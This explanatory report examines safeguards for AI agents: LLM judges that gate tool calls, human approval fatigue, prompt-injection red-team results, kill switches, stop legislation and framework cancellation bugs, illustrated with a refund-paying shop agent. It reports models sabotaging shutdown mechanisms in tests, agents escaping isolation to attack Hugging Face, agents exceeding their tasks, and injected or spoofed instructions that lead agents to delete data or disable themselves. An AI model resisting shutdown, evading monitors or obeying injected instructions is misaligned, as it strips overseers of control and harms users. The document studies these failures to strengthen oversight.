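Google's judge reads the user's prompt, the chat history, the list of tools, the company's rules and the proposed call. The gateway intercepts the call in the model's response, before the agent receives it. If the judge rejects the call, the gateway replaces the response with a denial and an explanation that the agent can pass on to the user.

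Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the judge blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it. The judge can't look up facts, so if a rule depends on the date of the earnings release, the agent's instructions must include that date.

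Google warns that the verdicts come from a language model and may vary, and it recommends reviewing them in a trial mode before enforcing them. The engine also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, so Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* requires agents to call their model without streaming. Chat services often stream so that customers can watch the answer appear, but if a shop turned streaming on for this reason, the engine wouldn't check its refunds.

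Google's refund example would work better as a fixed rule, since comparing 89 with 75 needs no interpretation. The judge is more useful for a rule such as "refund only items the customer has complained about", because applying it requires interpreting the complaint.

### How well people review commands

Whether a judge that misses one dangerous action in six is good enough depends on how many of those actions people would have caught. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and the dangerous command never ran.

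The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading commands after approving many harmless ones in a row. The decline may overstate the effect somewhat, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

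Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Adding a person's check to auto mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands in total, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it caught, so some commands were apparently hard for both.

The study has some serious limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have clicked more freely than they would at work. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study measured attention more than judgement. It is weak evidence about calls like the two refunds, where a careful reader could still be unsure what the customer wanted.

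Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded how severe the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

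People caught more in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task.

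There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%. The kinds of harm also differed. Anthropic's testers approved commands that nobody would want to run, whereas a participant who approved a $25 lounge pass may have wanted it.

In another group, a model decided which actions needed a person's approval. It correctly referred all 7 that did, and participants approved 46% of them. This group had only 10 prompts to answer, so fewer prompts did not make people stricter.

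A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, messages, deletions and private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, and this group blocked the fewest such actions overall. Yan concludes that "ask" looks cautious but only postpones the decision. The task never required reading private data, so choosing "never" for it wouldn't have interfered with the task, but participants couldn't have known that in advance.

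### Attacks on auto mode

A judge also has to withstand attempts to fool it. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and withheld a separate set. Anthropic then strengthened auto mode, mainly by giving the judge more context about the environment.

On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out result is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the judge to attacks it had never received. The attacks in both sets were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use.

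Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or fraud.

| Agent | With a judge | Without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But almost none succeeded without auto mode either, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to injection and is only weak evidence that the judge helps. The Codex result is better evidence, because OpenAI's Auto-review stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

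The comparison between the companies is less certain. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The ten runs of each scenario also resemble one another. If one counts scenarios instead of attempts, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios.

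The Decoder reports that in a separate browser test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 3.7% of cases without auto mode and in none with it. Auto mode clearly made more of a difference in this test, but it includes both the probe and the judge, so the test doesn't show which of them stopped the attacks.

Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the attack worked in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that the zero success rate does not hold for every attack.

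In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that a judge is better than constant prompts. But he points out that the judge still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results. He also doubts that any judge could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run a normal-looking setup tool that contains malicious code.

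### Do the agent and the judge share blind spots?

If a judge fails on the same calls as the agent, it adds less protection than you would expect from its overall error rate. This could happen because models with similar training misunderstand a request in the same way, or because the judge and the agent lack the same information.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested the second possibility. A user asks the agent to remove old build files, and the agent proposes `make clean`. The command's effect depends on a file in the project, so it deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A judge that reads only the conversation and the command receives the same text in both cases.

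The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each was paired with a task that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, and auto mode used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as its judge instead of an Anthropic model. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

The agent and the judge came from different makers, so similar training is an unlikely explanation. The judge lacked the information it needed. Under auto mode's instructions, the judge must examine a script that the agent has written, because the script's text appears in an earlier tool call. But if the script was already in the project, the agent sees its text only in a tool result, which the harness removes before the judge reads the transcript.

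Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in a sealed copy of the project and showing the judge what changed. If the judge refuses, the system restores the earlier state. They tested this with the same judge model outside Claude Code.

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted by the model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
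| The same, with effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, the judge could prevent harm only by blocking so broadly that it also stopped most of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the effects reduced harm further but did not reduce false positives. Giving the judge the observed effects lowered the false positive rate to 1.0%. Replacing auto mode's own judge in Claude Code with this check reduced the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%.

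A separate judge also did better than the agent checking its own work. When another system showed the agent its changes after each command and left it to undo them, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. That agent was reacting after the damage, so who made the judgement doesn't explain the whole gap.

This method suits a coding agent whose changes stay on one machine. It can't be used to test a refund, because the payment leaves the shop's systems and a sandbox can't reverse it. A malicious tool might also detect the sandbox and run harmlessly until the real run. The tests did not cover this case.

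The first possibility, that similar models misread requests in the same way, has weaker evidence. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when other people's jobs have similar names. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and so did auto mode's judge, according to Anthropic's description of the system at the time.

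Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe actions. Some were file edits that the judge never checked, but it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests on the border of what the user had authorized. The shop should expect its judge to do worst on such requests.

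The results don't show whether the miss rate was high because the judge and the agent were the same model. The researchers didn't run the same requests past a judge from another company, which might have found them just as hard. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would give one agent's mistakes to several judges and count how often each repeats them.

The judge's standard for a permissible call also matters. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode and four research systems on thousands of calls that a task did not need, such as a payment to a stranger while the agent was updating the rent. Each system's score was the share of these calls it allowed, with more weight on irreversible ones. Auto mode scored 0.30, and the other four scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limits on their arguments, would score 0.36.

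On the other hand, auto mode refused at most 8 of 316 calls that the tasks permitted, while the others refused between 17 and 127 of the same calls. Auto mode blocks calls that look destructive or leave a trusted environment, but it doesn't check whether a call is necessary. As a result, it rarely interrupts a programmer, but it would give a payment agent more freedom than the agent needs. Sharma and colleagues could score auto mode only on calls that its agent proposed, so its results come from a smaller set.

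The agent proposed each call because of an instruction in the system prompt. When the same instruction was in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. A judge that checks for the user's consent will treat such an instruction as consent, even if the user pasted it from someone else, as an Anthropic employee did with a prompt that sent out cloud passwords. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard denies" to auto mode. No user request can override them, and they cover sending secrets to outsiders.

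### Where to ask a person

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate is partly expected, because most single actions are harmless. But the tester study suggests that many people also approve without reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

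A plan gives people more to think about than a single command does. They see it once, before the work begins, and it describes a goal they care about in words they understand, so it is a better point to ask for approval than each of the many commands that follow. Still, people may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in it. The agent can also depart from an approved plan, so something still has to compare its later calls with the plan, and a judge can do that more cheaply than a person.

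Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Explicit "ask" rules make this possible in auto mode because they apply before the judge does. An operator can leave routine calls to the judge and have a person review the few that would be hard or impossible to undo.

The shop could let its judge compare refunds under $500 with the customer's complaint, and send the refund request for the $750 coffee machine to a supervisor. The supervisor should see the complaint, the photograph of the damage and the order's history, because the function call alone gives no reason to refuse. The agent can ask the customer with two messy orders whether they want a refund or a new cup, so it doesn't need a supervisor or a judgment about what the message probably meant.

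## What kinds of stop are there, and who may use them?

Fixed rules don't catch an agent that pays a $400 refund to everyone who has ever complained, and a judge that looks at one complaint at a time may find each refund reasonable. The shop needs a way to halt the whole run. The main kinds of stop, roughly from mildest to strongest, are these:

| Stop | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one call | The gateway returns a refusal and the agent continues | The agent may look for another route to the same result |
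| Halt after repeated refusals | The harness counts refusals and halts the agent at a set number | A few wrong refusals can end good work |
| Spending, step or time limit | The harness or gateway halts the work when a total reaches its cap | Long or busy jobs stop halfway |
| Pause | The harness stops calling the model but keeps the context, so that work can resume | Customers wait |
| Cancel | The harness ends the run for good | Somebody has to find out what is unfinished |
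| Revoke credentials | Services stop accepting the agent's password or token | Anything else that uses the same credential stops too |
| Forbid every call | One gateway rule refuses all tool calls | Every agent behind that gateway loses its tools |
| Terminate and block restart | Security software kills the agent's process and prevents a new one | The agent can't tidy up, and unsaved work is lost |

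The order is rough because the damage a stop does depends on the setup. Revoking a credential that only the refund agent uses does little damage, while cancelling a run halfway through 500 order changes could create problems that take days to sort out. Pausing and cancelling also don't always halt everything their names suggest.

### Refusal counters and other limits

In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent keeps working after a tool call is refused. Anthropic chose this so that a wrong refusal leads to one retry instead of ending the session. But an agent under an attacker's influence could keep trying harmful calls, so the harness halts the agent after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in one session, and a person takes over. When Claude Code runs without an interface, nobody is there to take over, so the harness ends the process.

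False alarms alone should seldom add up to 20 refusals. At the 0.4% false-positive rate that Anthropic measured, 20 wrong refusals would take about 5,000 calls on average. Three wrong refusals in a row are more likely, because errors cluster. If the judge wrongly refuses a command that the task needs, it may also refuse the agent's next two versions of that command.

A spending limit would halt the runaway refunds, but a refusal counter would not, since the gateway never refuses one. With a cap of $5,000 a day across all sessions, the agent could pay twelve refunds of $400, and the cap would stop the thirteenth, which would bring the total to $5,200. The shop would lose $4,800, compared with $24,000 if an employee noticed only after sixty refunds. The same cap would also block legitimate refunds if the shop recalled a faulty coffee machine and owed hundreds of customers their money on the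 same day.

Step and time limits catch other failures. An agent that keeps rereading the same order pays no refunds but runs up a bill for the model, and a cap on the number of turns stops it. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire after a set time. A forgotten agent then loses its access without anyone having to act, but a long job can also lose its access halfway through.

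### Cutting off tools, credentials and processes

To shut off every tool at a gateway, an operator can add a single Cedar rule, which AWS's *Common policy patterns* recommends for emergencies:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action,
  resource
);
```

Since forbid rules take priority, nobody has to find and remove existing permissions. AWS also gives narrower versions that disable one tool or block one user. The shop could forbid only `process_refund` and let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries.

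The forbid rule leaves the agent running. The model can keep proposing calls, which the gateway refuses, until something else ends the loop. A payment that the gateway has already forwarded still goes through.

Revoking credentials takes effect at the services the agent uses. It is much easier if each agent has its own identity. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's workload an identity whose access they can revoke. If the shop's agent logs in as an employee instead, revoking the login also locks out the employee, so a manager may hesitate to do it.

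The strongest stops act on the machine where the agent runs. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes one such product, the AI Kill Switch, part of a CrowdStrike platform that monitors agents inside an organization. According to CrowdStrike, a security team can use it to terminate an agent where it runs, block it from launching again and cut off its access to the company's network. Blocking the relaunch matters because servers often restart failed programs automatically, so killing the process alone might halt the agent for only a few seconds.

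### What a safe state means for an agent

Designers of industrial machinery also have to decide how abruptly a machine should stop. Under the standard IEC 60204-1, a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power, while a category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Abrupt stops can be dangerous. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt risky technology, gives the example of a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power carelessly can cause the release that the operator wants to prevent. Plants therefore shut down in a set order. A common design also moves the plant towards its safe state if power or a signal is lost, much as a gateway can fail closed.

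Killing an agent's process resembles a category 0 stop. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer and then records the payment in the order history. If someone kills the process between the two steps, the record won't show the refund, and the next agent or employee may pay the customer again. A category 1 stop would let the agent complete the record before removing its access. If an attacker may be steering the agent, though, it shouldn't be allowed to finish anything, and a separate program or a person should complete the record.

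A saw is safe once the blade stops moving. An agent's work can continue after the agent has halted, because, as Perez points out, it leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. A safe state for the refund agent might therefore mean that:

- no payment is in progress;
- no subagent or scheduled job can still act on its behalf;
- its credentials no longer work;
- somebody has a list of what it finished and what it left half done.

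The Singapore Consensus, an AI safety report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists several of the same steps for retiring an agent (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). It lists safe retirement as a subject for future research, so operators don't yet have an agreed procedure to follow.

Stopping the agent also doesn't undo what it did. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as a unit. An undo stack suits changes to the shop's own database, but to recover sixty refunds, the shop would have to dispute the payments or ask the customers for the money back.

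People may also depend on the agent that stops. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and the population goes without its main supply of drinking water for the days they take to recover. The shop has a much smaller version of this problem, which it can solve by having employees handle refunds while the agent is off.

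### What sets off a stop

The refusal counter and the spending cap are triggered when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, like a chemical plant's automatic shutdown. Anyone can read such a rule and predict when it will take effect, but someone has to choose the threshold in advance, and the rule misses errors that stay below it. For example, an agent that wrongly pays out $4,800 every day never reaches a daily cap of $5,000.

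An anomaly detector compares an agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. Sherlock suggests sending agents' calls through a gateway and watching for sudden spikes in call rates, unusually large requests for data and repeated refusals. At a shop that normally pays thirty refunds a day, sixty in one afternoon would stand out, even if they were ordinary returns after a big sale.

Such false alarms limit how strong an automatic stop can be. If a detector checks the agent every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, it raises about 88 false alarms a year. If the agent really goes wrong once a year and the detector catches it, only one alarm in 89 is real. A shop that terminated the agent at every alarm would have to restart it about 88 times a year for no reason. Pausing refunds for ten minutes while an employee looks at them is less disruptive, so the shop could tolerate that many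 false alarms.

IBM's AGENTSAFE framework uses what it calls a containment ladder. Bengio and colleagues describe its responses as growing with the severity of the anomaly, from slowing the agent's tool calls to isolating sensitive resources and, in critical cases, triggering a kill switch that the operator can't reverse.

Some failures have no spike to detect, and Perez describes agents that drift beyond their task through a series of small steps that each look sensible. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a monitor that looks for such sequences in *SafetyDrift* (2026), which Perez cites. The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If the agent is fast, three or four steps may give a person no time to react, so the monitor itself would have to pause the agent.

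People can recognize trouble that no threshold or detector covers, but giving them a stop button doesn't ensure that they will use it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed the man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

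Training and a clear duty to act don't guarantee that people will act either. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

### Which agent should be stopped?

The most common objection to kill switches is that they solve the easier part of the problem. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that a kill switch is a brake, and the driver still has to know when to use it. A security team has to detect the harm, work out which agent is causing it and act in time, then prove what the agent did. CrowdStrike's switch does come with a monitoring platform, but Cybernews gives no figures for how often the platform identifies the right agent or how long it takes. Those figures would matter more to a buyer than how quickly the switch works.

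An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to identify the agents behind an attack. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of the company's agents got around the controls meant to isolate them from one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Even a perfect kill switch at OpenAI would have been little help during those four days unless staff had used it for some other reason.

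The incident also shows that a defender can stop an attack without identifying the attacker, by closing off its own systems. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security, a company that tracks agents, similarly told IT Brew that IT teams should control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. He considers a universal switch nearly impossible and compares it to shutting down the internet globally.

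FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorses kill switches under human control, while the company's co-founder Bill Gates calls them "not enough" and urges continuous automated monitoring. An operator needs both, because monitoring alone cannot stop the damage it records.

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. This figure is probably too high for harmful systems in general, because a system that someone halts before it does harm is unlikely to enter a database of incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly the legal authority to intervene for misinformation, fraud and other economic or social harms, and mostly the technical means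 for physical harms and agents.

### Who may press the button?

Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing its emergency button. The emergency-stop standard ISO 13850 requires that a single human action trigger the stop and that the stop override all other functions. Letting anyone use the button carries a risk, because an abrupt halt can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority at first left its escalator buttons unmarked for fear of pranksters, and put up signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them.

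Where a wrong stop would do more harm, fewer people have the authority to order one. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The shop could combine the two models. Any employee who notices strange refunds could pause the refund tool, because an hour's delay does little harm. Only a manager could cancel the agent's work, and only a manager who had checked the records could turn refunds back on.

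The system also has to check who is issuing a stop. Perez cites a case from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. If an agent obeys any message saying "stop", attackers can easily disable it. Putting the stop button in a separate control panel that requires a login avoids this.

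A separate control also doesn't need the agent's cooperation. In controlled tests that Perez cites, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary work. But the results are a good reason not to give the agent permission to change its own stop. Attackers may target the stop too. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state.

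Bengio and colleagues make this separation part of their principle of interruptibility. People must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. They divide the work among three parties:

- Developers build the stops, outside the agent's reasoning loop, and include milder options than full termination.
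- Deployers, such as the shop, decide how serious a problem must be before someone intervenes.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs reverses its effects where necessary. This may be the deployer, the cloud platform or both.

The division is sensible, but the shared duty is the most likely to fail, because the shop and its cloud provider may each expect the other to clean up. They would have to assign the cleanup in their contract, since the Consensus binds neither of them.

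Perez argues that this kind of split is the central legal problem. Someone who notices danger on an escalator can also stop it, but control over an agent is divided among the model's developer, the business using it and the company running the servers. Each can stop a part, and none can stop everything. The business may notice the harm first, but it can't shut down the model. Perez therefore rejects a single kill switch and proposes a duty to maintain a stop at every point where someone could halt the system. Governments would also get emergency powers over the underlying infrastructure and access to the evidence needed to use them. Perez accepts that giving more people the power to stop an agent also means more mistaken stops, and that the law has to weigh this risk.

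### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state, but the article doesn't define a safe state. High-risk is a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, so the shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. The Act also requires businesses to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents certain serious risks. According to Perez, the Act doesn't specify who may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may resume.

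Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping.

The United States has no general law on stopping AI systems, but its government has already forced a shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. A shop whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for more than two weeks. That risk is a reason to keep a second model or a staffed refund desk ready.

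The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026, would create a formal power of this kind. By late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The bill, in the text posted by its sponsor, Ted Lieu, covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off all users or a single account, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

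After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, which would help investigators get the proof that Parnes says is hard to obtain. It would also have to warn users where practicable. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

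The bill's list of incidents includes sabotage of a shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario". The last term is very broad because it covers a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, it might include an agent that refunds every customer who has complained.

But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so as written it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. That attack prompted the bill, which Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

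Critics doubt that the government would use the power well. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says officials are very unlikely to be able to act fast enough against an intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The objection about speed is strong for attacks that last minutes but weaker for a model that stays dangerous for weeks. The bill's duty to maintain a working stop would also help a company that wanted to act on its own.

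The Senate counterpart, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried on September 16 to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

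Neither bill would help anyone find the agent responsible. A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on September 9, comes closer. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

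## Does a paused or cancelled agent really stop?

When a manager cancels the refund agent's run and the screen shows that it has stopped, the manager will assume that no more refunds can go out. Whether this is true depends largely on the agent framework, the library of code a developer uses to build the harness. Most frameworks let developers hold a call for approval, cancel a run or set a time limit, and their documentation describes these controls in simple terms. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that when a tool call needs approval, "the run pauses until you approve or reject it".

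An operator could reasonably take such controls to promise four things:

1. An action that needs approval doesn't run before someone decides.
2. An action that someone rejects never runs.
3. An action that someone approves runs only once.
4. Nothing takes effect after the framework reports a cancellation or timeout.

In July 2026, the developer of SoundGate, a program that enforces these promises from outside the framework, tested six widely used open-source frameworks against them. The basic tests used fixed scripts in place of a language model, so any failure had to come from the framework. None of the six kept all the promises that applied to it.

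### Four ways a stop can fail

Suppose the shop builds its agent with LangChain's LangGraph framework. To handle the refund for the $750 coffee machine, the workflow starts two branches at once. One asks a supervisor to approve the refund and the other pays it. The developer has read in LangChain's documentation that an interrupt will "pause graph execution" (the graph is the workflow), and so expects the payment to wait.

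- 10:00:00: Both branches start.
- 10:00:01: The approval branch pauses and sends the supervisor a request. The other branch pays the $750.
- 10:20:00: The supervisor rejects the refund, but the customer already has the money.

In LangGraph, an interrupt pauses only its own branch, so a sibling branch in the same step keeps running (a sibling leak). A faster supervisor couldn't stop that branch, because the sibling finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that could deliver the supervisor's decision.

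Other frameworks, such as OpenAI's, let the developer attach the approval to the refund tool. The refund then waits, but other calls from the same turn can still run. If the model proposes the refund together with an email saying that the $750 is on its way, the email goes out at once. The supervisor can still refuse the refund, but the customer has already been told to expect it.

The next failure happens when a paused step resumes, because LangGraph restarts the step from its beginning, not from the line where it paused. For example, if a step gives a customer a $20 voucher and then pauses for a supervisor to approve a refund, resuming the step runs the voucher action again.

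- 14:00: The step issues the voucher and pauses for approval.
- 14:30: The supervisor approves.
- 14:30: The step starts again, issues a second voucher, finds the approval and pays the refund.

LangChain documents that code before an interrupt runs again when the agent resumes. It advises developers to put side effects after the interrupt or make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing further. Developers can also wrap each side effect in a LangGraph task, whose stored result is reused on resuming. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a post on LangChain's forum, a developer whose steps opened with code that was supposed to run exactly once complained that splitting each step in two felt like "ceremony forced by the runtime".

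Cancellation can fail when a tool runs on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. The framework can stop waiting for the thread without stopping the thread itself.

- 15:00:00: The refund tool starts preparing a $400 payment on a worker thread.
- 15:00:02: A manager cancels the run, and the framework reports that it has stopped.
- 15:00:05: The thread finishes its preparation and sends the payment.

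A time limit can fail in the same way, and a retry makes the result worse.

- 16:00:00: The refund tool starts, with a limit of 30 seconds.
- 16:00:30: The framework reports a timeout.
- 16:00:31: The agent tries again and pays the $400.
- 16:00:34: The original call also gets through, and the customer receives another $400.

### Where the frameworks differ

| Framework | Sibling runs during an approval pause | Step repeats its effects on resuming | Effect lands after cancellation | Effect lands after a reported timeout |
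|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, from a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate before a tool runs | Not tested | Yes | No, but the report itself comes late |

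Every framework with an approval gate had the sibling leak. These frameworks count as four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a version of LangGraph in another programming language. CrewAI had no approval gate that could leak, because its built-in human review came after a tool had run.

The other failures are avoidable, because some frameworks avoid them. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks record completed work and don't repeat it when they resume. CrewAI's timeout report was accurate, but it came only after the late work had finished, so the time limit didn't stop that work. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so the tests imposed one from the surrounding program, as developers commonly do.

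Whether cancellation worked depended on how the developer had written the tool. Asynchronous Python code regularly hands control back to the framework, which can then cancel it. Three of the frameworks cancelled such tools cleanly and failed only when the same work ran on a worker thread. A shop could therefore test its cancel button successfully, replace one tool with a threaded version, and lose the protection without warning. LangGraph.js let even asynchronous work finish, because JavaScript can't interrupt it.

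To find out when the sibling leak occurs, SoundGate's developer generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions on parallel branches in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path ran, and neither did the 331 parallel actions due in later steps. The shop can therefore avoid the leak in LangGraph by putting the payment after the approval on the same path.

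### How often do models trigger the leak?

A sibling leak can happen only when a step contains at least two calls. When a model chooses the calls, the risk depends on how often it proposes a consequential action alongside another call. SoundGate's developer gave four models three tasks, with 100 runs of each. A LangGraph workflow put an approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other.

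| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| All four | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

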